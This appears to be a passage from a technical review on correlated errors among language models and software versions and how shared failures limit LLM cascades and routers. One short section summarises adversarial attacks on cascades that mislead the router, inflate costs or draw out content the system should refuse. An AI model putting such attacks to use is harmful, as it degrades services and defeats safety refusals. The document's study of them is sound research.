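The result explains why systems fail on the same inputs, whether or not they give the same wrong answer, since Eckhardt and Lee counted both cases as coincident errors. Littlewood and colleagues point out that difficulty depends on how people build the systems, so the term is broader here than in ordinary speech. An easy question can have a high θ if most models have learned the same falsehood about it.

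This weakens Goel and colleagues' check on question difficulty, in which they graded questions by how many models answered them correctly. That grade is effectively an estimate of θ, and it cannot be used to tell hard questions from misleading ones.

### When two methods have different weaknesses

The small and large models in a cascade differ in size and often in training, so treating them as two draws from one pool is a rough approximation. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to systems built by two different methods, A and B, each with its own θ:

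joint failure rate = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive when the questions that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. Suppose A fails on 10% of the first half of the questions and 50% of the second, while B does the reverse. Each fails on 30% overall, but within either half they fail together on only 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%. That is less than the 9% expected from independent errors, and much less than the 13% expected when the same half is hard for both.

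In theory, two systems can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that this has much practical use. They know of one experiment with a negative correlation, which they call rather contrived, and see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. They also warn against choosing a method only because its weaknesses differ from another method's. If method B makes many more errors than method A, a system built with B may still fail on most of the inputs that are hard for A, and the mixed pair can be worse than two systems built with A.

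Both formulas assume that the two systems fail independently on any given question. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) examined what happens when engineers test and correct the programs after writing them. If both programs go through the same tests, they change in related ways, and some kinds of testing make each program more reliable but the two less diverse. Tuning two language models against the same benchmarks could have a similar effect. Training one model on another's answers breaks the independence assumption more directly, and the two models can then fail together more often than the difficulty of the questions predicts.

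### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification for an anti-missile system. Each program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

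The students agreed not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a separate reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict only about 126 inputs with multiple failures, which is 100 standard deviations below the observed number.

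All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed so far occurred at both universities, so common backgrounds at one university do not explain the overlap. About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, a program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and whenever the second program failed, the first did too.

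However, a shared misconception did not always make programs fail together. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. The rest of each program affected which inputs exposed the fault.

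Knight and Leveson considered two explanations for the shared faults. Some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, or compilers and tests may catch one-off slips but miss typical human misconceptions. They limited their conclusion to this application. The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

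Redundancy still helped in the experiment, according to Littlewood and colleagues, who report that groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single programs.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

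On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the programs used different languages and each failed at least once, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

The researchers read the code and found one dominant mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Given a radius of 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not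 fit. The failing programs came from four of the five agent systems. Finding the same wrong geometry in the code is stronger evidence of a shared misconception than a correlation between failures.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a broader range of tasks, using 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. For each pair of programs, they counted the tests that both failed and compared that number with the overlap expected by chance, given how many each failed. The overlap averaged 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

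Failures overlapped more between programs from the same model than between programs from different models, especially on edge cases. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Stronger models had more distinctive failures. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap of any pair, at 0.80, while a pair of weak models reached 2.40. Goel and colleagues found the opposite trend on multiple-choice questions, so models may not generally become more similar as they become more capable.

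The chance baseline treats all tests as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that differences in difficulty alone would push the overlap above this baseline, so the statistic cannot show that the programs share a misconception. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand to look for causes. On one problem, which required working out how values on a grid connect, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault of relying on totals, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring where the values were. Two models can share a misconception and still fail on different inputs, in which case the overlap in failures understates how similar their mistakes are.

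### Overlapping training data

The usual explanation for shared misconceptions is that all large models learn from much of the same public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests this is one reason GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini make similar forecasting errors, since the same text would give them the same narratives and the same sense of how often events happen. It suggests that the models' similar architecture and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, also contribute. A correlation between forecasts cannot distinguish between these proposed explanations.

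Kim and colleagues' regression found more agreement between models from the same company. Such models tend to share data, code and training methods, and any of these could explain the agreement. A direct test of the effect of shared data would be to train otherwise identical models on collections of text that overlap by different amounts, then compare their errors.

Theory suggests what kind of errors models are likely to share because of their training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, would produce errors even if that text contained none. Errors are likely where no pattern connects a question to its answer, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

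Two models trained on the same text would therefore both be unreliable on the same rarely mentioned people. But this alone would not make them give the same wrong date. If each picked one of the 364 wrong days of the year at random, they would match once in 364 times. Rare facts, like hard questions, cause both models to fail together, but comparing their answers would expose most of these failures.

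Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, so the model learns a frequently repeated falsehood just as it learns a common true statement. Other models trained on the same pages will tend to learn the falsehood too. This would explain why models choose the same wrong option so much more often than they would by chance. However, neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues traced the errors they counted to particular documents. Models can also choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible, even if no web page states it.

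### Small models trained on the answers of large ones

Companies often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. If the large model answers a training question incorrectly, the small model learns that answer as if it were correct. In a cascade built from such a pair, the large model might then correct few of the small model's mistakes.

This is plausible but hard to test with released models, because outsiders often don't know which models learned from which. The trend Goel and colleagues found is weak evidence about distillation, because they left out pairs of models from the same developer.

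Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing the mechanism, although its strong models learn from weak ones rather than the other way around. Goel and colleagues first trained weak models of one to three billion parameters on correct labels for 15 language tasks, each with two possible answers. They then used the weak models to label new examples and trained strong models of seven to nine billion parameters on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong models on correct labels.

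The strong model trained on correct labels got some test questions right that the weak teacher got wrong. The strong student trained on the teacher's labels was right on only 71.9% of those questions. On the other 28% it gave the same wrong answer as the teacher, because each question had only one wrong answer. Some of this is noise, since training on a different random sample of examples changes about 11% of a model's answers. The rest suggests that the student picked up some of the teacher's errors, although answers may also change more easily on questions the teacher got wrong.

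The students also learned useful knowledge from their teachers. When the teacher was right and the strong model trained on correct labels was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Distillation could likewise make a small model more accurate while making its remaining errors more like those of the large one. Whether that helps a cascade depends on how many errors distillation removes and how many others the large model can no longer correct. Testing this would require training the same small model with and without the large model's outputs, then counting the cases where both the small and large models are wrong.

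### Instruction tuning and architecture

Instruction-tuned models are base models trained further on examples of requests and good responses. Goel and colleagues found that their trend was steeper among these models than among base models. They suggest this may be because different developers use similar instruction data, but they did not test this explanation.

They also compared two architectures. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process a passage by relating its words directly to one another. Mamba models instead carry a compressed summary forward through the passage. The comparison used Falcon3 Mamba 7B, the transformer Falcon3 7B from the same developer, and two transformers from other developers whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the Mamba model's. The table gives the CAPA similarity for each pair, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

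| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Every pair of models is more alike after instruction tuning, with CAPA higher by about 0.05 for pairs that include the Mamba model and 0.13 for pairs of transformers. This before-and-after comparison is more informative than a correlation across unrelated models, but it is not a controlled experiment, since each developer chose its own data and methods. Part of the increase may also reflect greater confidence, which raises CAPA.

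Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning in determining whether models make the same mistakes. Among the base models, the two Falcon3 models are the most similar pair despite their different architectures, which supports this conclusion. The instruction-tuned models fit it less well, because the Falcon3 transformer is more similar to Llama and Mistral than to the Falcon3 Mamba model. Architecture may still have some effect, and a single Mamba model can't settle the question.

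### Ambiguous questions and shared prompts

Some shared errors come from ambiguous questions. Both models may choose a different reading from the answer key's and be marked wrong, even though neither lacks any knowledge. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, two conditions in the specification did not make clear which of two angles to compare. The choice affects the result only because the required comparison function has limited precision. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used a different angle from the reference program and failed on borderline cases.

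Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the errors in the angle conditions better than the circle mistake, which is a plain error of geometry. Knight and Leveson, who had revised the same specification after an earlier study, did not blame its wording for any of the common faults they described.

The prompt may also cause shared mistakes. Ali tested whether one model's errors on different questions tend to occur together, as they should if the questions depend on the same missing knowledge. The errors showed no detectable pattern when answers were drawn independently, but one appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt. Because Ali varied these conditions deliberately, this is experimental evidence that the test procedure can create patterns in errors. The test covered only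 one model, but a cascade often sends both of its models the same prompt, and a misleading example in it could affect both.

### Inputs designed to make models fail

People can also cause shared errors on purpose. An adversarial input is one designed to make a model fail, and some adversarial text written for one model also works on others. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) cites earlier work in which the same kind of added text drew harmful output from many different language models. Because the experimenter controls the cause, such results are direct evidence of common weaknesses, though they concern inputs that ordinary users would hardly ever write.

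Sun and colleagues studied attacks on whole cascades. The attacker can change only the text of a request, within limits, and not the models or the router. In one scenario, the attacker can inspect the small models and the rule that decides when to escalate. In the other, the attacker can only send requests and observe the answers, response times or costs. The attacker may aim to lower accuracy, raise the operator's costs, or obtain content the system should refuse.

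Across nine benchmarks and 33 cascade configurations, the attacks lowered accuracy by up to 84.6% and raised token costs by up to 148.9%. These figures do not measure shared errors alone, because an attacker can mislead just the small model and the router so that the request never reaches the large model. To make the cascade fail even after escalation, an attacker has to find an input that affects both models.

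To defend cascades, Sun and colleagues call for designs and training methods that account for how the parts interact, since protecting each part separately leaves the connections between them open to attack. Limiting escalations would cap the extra computation but would not correct any wrong answers.

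## Why confidence scores and learned routers miss shared errors

A cascade would waste fewer calls to the large model if its router could predict when both models will be wrong. Confidence scores are poorly suited to this because they estimate only whether the small model is wrong. Escalation helps only if the small model is wrong and the large model is right.

Suppose an operator can escalate only one of two requests, and escalation never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The first request is an obscure question. The small model has a 90% chance of being wrong, but there is only a 5% chance that it is wrong and the large model is right. The second is a routine calculation, for which those chances are 40% and 35%. A router that ranks requests by the small model's chance of error escalates the obscure question, although escalating the calculation has seven times the expected gain in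 accuracy.

### The best rule for a fixed number of escalations

Suppose a cascade may escalate k requests out of a batch. The router knows something about each one, such as the small model's answer and its confidence. Given that information, escalating a request changes the expected number of correct answers by

gain = P(rescue) − P(harm)

The expected number of correct answers is the small model's own total plus the gains of the escalated requests.

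Suppose a rule escalates request A but not request B, which has a larger gain. Escalating B instead of A raises the expected number of correct answers without changing the number of large-model calls. Repeating such swaps ends with the k requests that have the largest gains, so no other rule with k escalations can do better. If fewer than k requests have a positive gain, the operator should escalate only those.

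Wang and colleagues give this exchange argument for a fixed budget. The two-model rule behind it comes from Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, who extended Mozannar and Sontag's work on when a classifier should defer to an expert. Their version escalates a request when the large model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than a set amount, which represents the cost of the call. The two versions are equivalent because each model's chance of being right includes the chance that both are right, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves P(rescue) − P(harm).

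An error detector ranks requests by the small model's chance of being wrong, which is P(rescue) + P(joint failure). It therefore weights joint failures and rescues equally and ignores harms. This ranking is sure to match a ranking by expected gain from using the large model if the large model corrects every mistake and causes no harms.

In the invented example of 1,000 questions, a perfect error detector needs 300 calls to reach 86% accuracy, and a perfect rescue detector needs only 160. With a budget of 160 calls, the rescue detector still reaches 86%. The error detector cannot distinguish the 160 rescues from the 140 joint failures, so if it picks among them at random, it finds about 85 rescues and reaches 78.5%.

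### How much accuracy escalation adds

The accuracy of a cascade depends on four numbers. Let a_S be the small model's accuracy on all requests and b the share escalated. Among the escalated requests, let w be the small model's error rate and a_T the large model's accuracy. The small model would have been right on a share 1 − w of those requests, and the cascade gives up these correct answers. In return it gets the large model's correct answers, a share a_T. The cascade's accuracy is therefore

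Q(b) = a_S − b(1 − w) + b·a_T = a_S + b(a_T − 1 + w)

The formula appears in Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (a different Chen from the one behind FrugalGPT).

In one example, a small model has 80% accuracy overall, and a router escalates 20% of requests. The small model is wrong on 60% of the escalated requests and right on 40%. If the large model is right on 90% of them, the cascade's accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 90%. If the large model is right on only half, the cascade's accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 82%. If the large model is also right on 40%, escalation gains nothing, and below 40% it lowers accuracy.

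The router is equally good at finding errors in all these cases, since w stays at 60%. Shared errors set an upper limit on a_T. If both models fail on half of the escalated requests, the large model can be right on at most the other half, however accurate it is on other requests.

Chen also compares a cascade with one that escalates the same number of requests at random. Writing a_L for the large model's accuracy on all requests, the difference is

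b[w − (1 − a_S)] + b[a_T − a_L]

The first term is the benefit of finding requests on which the small model is unusually likely to be wrong. The second is negative when the large model does worse on those requests than it does overall. Suppose the large model scores 90% overall but only 50% on escalated requests. The first term is then 0.20 × 0.40 = +8 points, and the second is 0.20 × (−0.40) = −8 points. Small-model errors are three times as common among the escalated requests as among all requests, yet the cascade is no more accurate than one that escalates at random.

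Finding errors helps a lot with some model pairs. Chen paired GPT-5-nano with Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5-nano was right on 74.8% of questions when it took the most common of five answers, and Opus scored 92.1%. A router based on how much the five answers agreed beat random escalation by 12.1 points. When Chen added noise until the agreement score was almost useless, the advantage fell to 1.2 points.

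Shared errors affect Chen's estimate of how many calls a good router saves. By this estimate, a cascade with a perfect error detector needs 1 − a_S/a_L times as many large-model calls as random escalation to reach the same accuracy, where a_S and a_L are the small and large models' accuracies. This holds only if the large model is as accurate on the small model's mistakes as on everything else. In the invented example, raising accuracy from 70% to 78% takes about 667 large-model calls with random escalation, and the formula gives 98 with a perfect detector. The true number is 150, because the large model corrects only 53% of the small model's mistakes, compared with its overall accuracy of 82%.

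### When confidence alone is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues set out to explain why many cascades with a simple confidence threshold work well. Such a threshold escalates the requests on which the small model is least likely to be right. The best rule escalates those on which the large model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by the most. The threshold does as well as the best rule when both rank the requests in the same order.

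This happens if the large model is equally likely to be right on every request, for example because it is always right. It can also happen when the large model is less accurate on harder requests, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly than the small model's. The table gives made-up probabilities of a correct answer for three requests and two possible large models.

| Request | Small model | Large model 1 | Gain | Large model 2 | Gain |
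|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 95% | 5 points |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 90% | 30 points |
| Hard | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 35% | 5 points |

A confidence threshold escalates the hard request before the medium one. That is the right order with large model 1, but large model 2 is also weak on the hard request, so the medium request should be escalated first. For longer cascades, Dekoninck and colleagues prove that thresholds match their optimal strategy only if, among other conditions, the estimated quality of the later models is the same for every request.

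Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which a confidence threshold can fail: the larger model is a specialist, some labels are wrong, or the data changes between training and use. They tested each with image classifiers. In the specialist test, the larger model was trained on every dog image in ImageNet but only a fraction of the other images. The threshold sent it non-dog images, on which it was no help. When the larger model was trained on all the images, taking its confidence into account helped little.

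The test with wrong labels comes closest to testing shared errors. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 categories in another dataset, so neither model could learn to recognise those categories. The small model was unsure about these images, so the threshold sent them to the larger model, which did no better.

They also trained a small network that uses the small model's output probabilities to predict the difference between the two models' correctness. Training it requires both models' answers, but using it requires only the small model's output. In all three situations, it gave higher accuracy than the threshold at the same number of escalations over much of the range. With noisy labels, for example, it learned not to escalate images where the small model's confidence was extremely low.

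Such a network can help only if the small model's output contains information about the large model's errors. If it contains none, the best prediction for every request is the large model's average accuracy, so the learned rule becomes an ordinary confidence threshold. The network can also overfit to its training images, as it did in one version of the dog test even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

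### Detecting errors is easier than detecting rescues

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested the same distinction on language models in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. They used 250 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and two of Google's open Gemma-3 models, with one billion and twelve billion parameters. They had the smaller model answer each problem ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. This measure, a simplified form of *semantic entropy*, is zero when all ten answers agree.

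The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.871 at identifying the small model's errors but only 0.734 at identifying rescues. On a second sample of 150 problems, the figures were 0.863 and 0.648.

Both models were wrong on 42.8% of the problems in the larger sample, so a perfect router would have scored 57.2%. The small model scored 37.2% and the large one 48.4%. The best cascade escalated 56% of the problems and scored 52.8%, which is better than the large model alone.

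The published rates imply that the router escalated about 141 problems. Of these, 45 were solved only by the large model (rescues), 6 only by the small model (harms), 13 by both and 77 by neither (joint failures). The router found 45 of the 50 possible rescues, but more than half of its escalations were joint failures. Escalating the same number of problems at random would have included about 60 joint failures, so the router's signal favored joint failures as well as rescues.

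Pishehvar and colleagues attribute the gap to problem difficulty. Both models solve the easy problems and fail on the hardest, so rescues, where the large model corrects the small model's error, are most common on problems of medium difficulty. They estimated difficulty by counting the calculation steps in the reference solution. The count somewhat predicted the small model's errors (AUROC 0.649) but predicted rescues no better than chance (0.522). Ranking by difficulty puts the hardest problems first, and both models often fail on those.

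Semantic entropy reflects more than difficulty, since it beat the step count at identifying both errors and rescues in the larger sample. But it was no better than the step count at predicting when the large model would fail (0.639 against 0.633). The researchers infer that the small model's answers are informative about the large model mostly because they reflect difficulty that both models share.

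The extra answers also took a lot of compute. Pishehvar and colleagues estimated from the models' sizes that a large-model answer takes twelve times as much compute as a small-model one. By that estimate, the best cascade used 39% more compute than sending every problem to the large model. With five answers per problem instead of ten, some versions of the cascade used less compute than the large model and were at least as accurate. The researchers abandoned a similar test on PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular subjects, because both models lacked the necessary knowledge and escalating questions to the large model could help little.

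### Training a router on rescues and harms

An obvious response is to train the router to predict rescues and harms directly. Wang and colleagues did this in Signed Rescue Routing, published in September 2026. Their router uses one small network to predict each outcome and ranks requests by the difference between the two predictions. Both networks read features such as the small model's highest option probability, its margin over the second-highest, and the length of the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 5,165 multiple-choice questions, using half the questions from each benchmark to train the routers and the rest to test them.

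For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a network with the same size and features to predict only the small model's errors. The table shows their reported accuracy when each router escalates 25% or 50% of requests.

| Router ranks requests by | 25% escalated | 50% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 63.5% | 65.4% |
| Low confidence | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| Predicted error | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| Predicted rescue | 66.5% | 68.7% |
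| Predicted rescue minus harm | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Actual rescue minus harm (oracle) | 71.1% | 74.2% |

The routers rank in the order the exchange argument predicts, but some of the results contradict each other. As noted earlier, the paper's rescue rate per call at 25% implies more rescues than the 12.4% in the whole test set.

The problem also appears at smaller budgets. With 10% of requests escalated, the paper reports that 78% of those escalations are rescues and 8% are harms. That should raise accuracy by 7 points, but the reported increase is 3.2. The oracle's reported accuracy at the 25% budget is also wrong. All the rescues fit within a quarter of the requests, so it should be 74.2% instead of 71.1%. These errors make the reported advantage over error prediction, 1.5 points at 25% and 1.3 at 50%, weak evidence for training on rescues and harms. The case for that training rests on the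 proof, which does not depend on these measurements.

Even a correct training target does not help a router when a confident wrong answer looks just like a right one. Wang and colleagues list "confidently shared misconceptions" among their router's expected failures and call for stronger features to address them.

### Predicting disagreement between the models

Training on rescues requires an answer key for both models, which is hard to get for open-ended tasks. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, developed a score that needs only the models' answers. They call it *corrected disagreement*:

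score = P(large model's answer differs from the small model's) − P(two answers from the large model differ)

The first part of the score estimates whether escalation would change the answer. The second part lowers the score when the large model has low confidence, because a different answer is then less likely to be an improvement.

The score approximates the best rule. For a given request, let q(y) be the probability that an answer y is correct and s(y) the probability that the large model gives it. If the small model answered y_S, the true gain is

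gain = Σ q(y)·s(y) − q(y_S)

where the sum, over all possible answers, is the large model's chance of being right. An answer key would be needed to estimate q. Noorani and colleagues replace it with s, treating the large model's own answers as the truth:

score = Σ s(y)² − s(y_S)

Since s(y_S) is the chance that the large model repeats the small model's answer, and Σ s(y)² is the chance that two of the large model's answers match, this is the same score as before. Suppose the large model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so two of its answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the small model answered B, the score is 0.68 − 0.20 = 0.48. If it answered A, the score is 0.68 − 0.80 = −0.12, and the router keeps the small model's answer.

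The substitution is exact if the large model's probabilities match the true ones, and it becomes less accurate as the large model makes more errors. This is easiest to see when the large model always gives the same answer to a question. In the table, the correct answer is A.

| Outcome | Small model | Large model | Score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | A | A | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue | B | A | 1 | 1 |
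| Harm | A | B | 1 | −1 |
| Same wrong answer | B | B | 0 | 0 |
| Different wrong answers | B | C | 1 | 0 |

If the large model reliably repeats the small model's wrong answer, the score is zero, the same as when both are right. Skipping the call is correct for the budget, because the call would not change the answer. But the user still receives a wrong answer, and the score does not indicate the error. The score is highest when the models are wrong in different ways, so the cascade wastes a call. It is just as high when the large model would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

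In the invented example, a perfect predictor of disagreement would escalate 250 questions: the 160 rescues, the 40 harms and the 50 questions with different wrong answers. It avoids the 90 shared wrong answers that a perfect error detector would escalate, but it also escalates the harms, so its accuracy only matches the large model's 82%. It gains a net 48 correct answers per 100 calls, compared with 53 for the error detector. With only 10 harms, it would gain 68 per 100 calls, so predicting disagreement works better than detecting errors when the large model rarely replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

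The results from Noorani and colleagues fit this. When they estimated the probabilities by drawing many answers, at escalation rates up to 40%, routing by corrected disagreement beat even routing by the small model's exact chance of being right. At very high rates, corrected disagreement did slightly worse because it also escalated harms.

A deployed cascade cannot get answers from the large model before deciding whether to call it. Noorani and colleagues therefore collected several answers from both models in advance and trained predictors of the two parts of the score. They compared these predictors with one trained on an answer key to recognise the small model's correct answers. The table shows accuracy with 20% of requests escalated and one small-model answer per request.

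| Benchmark | Small model alone | Trained on correctness | Corrected disagreement | Exact gain known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 38.0% | 46.0% | 51.3% | 57.8% |
| Spider (database queries) | 49.9% | 60.1% | 60.8% | 69.8% |
| AceCode (programming) | 44.7% | 50.1% | 51.9% | 64.6% |

Corrected disagreement did better on all three, by 5.3 points in mathematics but only 0.7 on database queries and 1.8 in programming. It still fell well short of the possible gain. On AceCode, it added 7.2 points, while a router given the exact gain would have added 19.9.

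Noorani and colleagues also tested agents, AI systems that carry out a task as a series of actions. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a small model chose each action and could pass the decision to a larger system trained for the task. With about 40% of actions escalated, the agent completed 46% of 200 tasks when the router used corrected disagreement. It completed 14.5% when the router used the consistency of the small model's proposed actions, less than the 20% from random escalation. On a second test, where the large model struggled, subtracting the large model's disagreement with itself did not clearly help.

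### Routers that read a model's internal activations

Noorani and colleagues' predictors use the small model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, rather than relying on its answer alone. A simple classifier trained on activations is called a *probe*. Activations can contain information about a question that is missing from the final answer or its probability.

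Pishehvar and colleagues found that a probe trained on rescue outcomes predicted them better than semantic entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.848 compared with 0.733. The small model has no direct access to the large one, so the probe must be using features of the question that affect both. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) likewise reports that simple classifiers on the activations of one open model can compete with more complex routers. Routers that see only the text of a request have less information, and Chen's text-only router captured almost none of the possible gain on a pool of fifteen models.

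*ReLope* (2026) uses activations to decide when a small model that reads both images and text should hand over to a larger one. Its probe is trained to predict whether the small model's answer is correct. Better activations can improve that prediction, but when the small model is wrong, the training target is the same whether the larger model would be right or also wrong.

A router can avoid this by predicting each model's success separately. The best rule needs only the difference between the two models' chances of being right, so the router need not predict rescues directly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each model to predict from its activations, before it wrote anything, whether it would succeed. Their router picked the model with the highest predicted chance of success minus a penalty for cost. With two models, it escalates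 when the predicted gain in success exceeds the added penalty.

On the MATH benchmark, the probe-based router matched the 92% accuracy of the best option, the open model GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, and cost about 70% less. It chose among five options, three of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. These figures do not separately measure how well the probes recognised questions that every option would get wrong.

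The large model's failures also became harder to predict as it improved. When GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort, its average accuracy on the mathematics tests rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of the simple probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so some of the information was still there but harder to extract. If this pattern holds for other models, operators will find it hardest to predict whether the large model will succeed when it reasons at length.

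Reading the large model's activations requires running the prompt through that model, which takes compute even if it writes no answer. Companies with closed models also generally do not expose their activations. *LLM Router* (2026) instead uses one open model's activations to predict whether other models, including closed ones, will be correct. Training it still requires graded answers from each of those models.

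*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) evaluated four main types of error detector and found that all of them did significantly worse on errors that a model repeats every time, including types that do not depend on comparing repeated answers. To catch these errors, it proposes a probe that reads a second model's activations as that model processes the answer. Larger models from a different series tended to work best as the second model. The method depends on the second model reacting differently to the falsehood. If both models in a cascade have learned the same falsehood, there may be no sign of an error in either the small model's confidence or the large model's activations.

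## The limit set by questions that every model gets wrong

The ceiling of 1 − β also holds for pools of more than two models, where β, the all-wrong rate, is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. It applies to voting as well as to routers and cascades.

For large pools of current models, that accuracy ceiling appears to be close to 100% on several standard tests. A study of 67 models reported a lower ceiling in June 2026, but three months later an audit traced every question that all the models had missed on the study's main test to an evaluation error. The ceiling can still be low for the two models in a typical cascade.

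### The ceiling and the oracle's gain

If every model is wrong on a share β of the questions, a system that returns one model's answer has an accuracy of at most 1 − β, because it is wrong on those questions whichever model it chooses. An oracle reaches this limit by choosing a correct model on every other question, where at least one model is right.

An operator usually wants to know how much a second or third model could add to the best one. If the best single model has accuracy a, the oracle's gain over it is (1 − β) − a. Since 1 − a is the best model's error rate,

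oracle gain = P(best model wrong) − β

This is the share of questions that the best model gets wrong and at least one other model gets right. In the invented example, the best model gets 18% of the questions wrong, and 14% of the questions are ones that every model gets wrong. The difference is 4 percentage points, which corresponds to the 40 harms.

Routing can add little accuracy either because a model is rarely wrong or because the other models share most of its errors. A model that is right on 98 of 100 questions leaves at most two points to gain, even if the other models never share its errors, so the operator hardly needs a router. If a model is right on 82 of 100 questions and all the others also fail on 17 of the 18 it misses, routing can add at most one point.

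The proof covers only systems that return an answer some model in the pool has already given. If two models estimate a quantity at 90 and 110 and the true value is 100, their average is right even though both are wrong. A model that reads the other models' answers and writes a new one can also exceed the ceiling, and so can a debate in which models revise their answers. Asking the same model again also produces a new answer, so β refers to one fixed set of answers.

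### Why larger pools have higher ceilings

Adding a model can only remove questions from the all-wrong set, so β never rises as a pool grows. How fast it falls depends on how unevenly the errors are spread across questions. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, a randomly drawn model fails on question x with probability θ(x). If models fail independently of one another on a given question, all m of them fail with probability θ(x)^m, and β is the average of this probability over all questions.

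The table compares two sets of questions on which each model is wrong 30% of the time. In one set, every question is equally hard. In the other, which is the earlier example, each model's error rate is 10% on half the questions and 50% on the other half.

| Models in the pool | β if all questions are equally hard | β if half are easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.6% |
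| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.05% |

With ten models, almost all of the remaining value in the last column comes from the hard half. If some questions had a θ of 1, β could never fall below the share of questions with that θ, however many models the operator added.

β is largest in two-model cascades. It was 25.8% for the Qwen pair and 42.8% for the Gemma pair described earlier. A low all-wrong rate across dozens of models therefore doesn't mean that two of them will rarely be wrong together.

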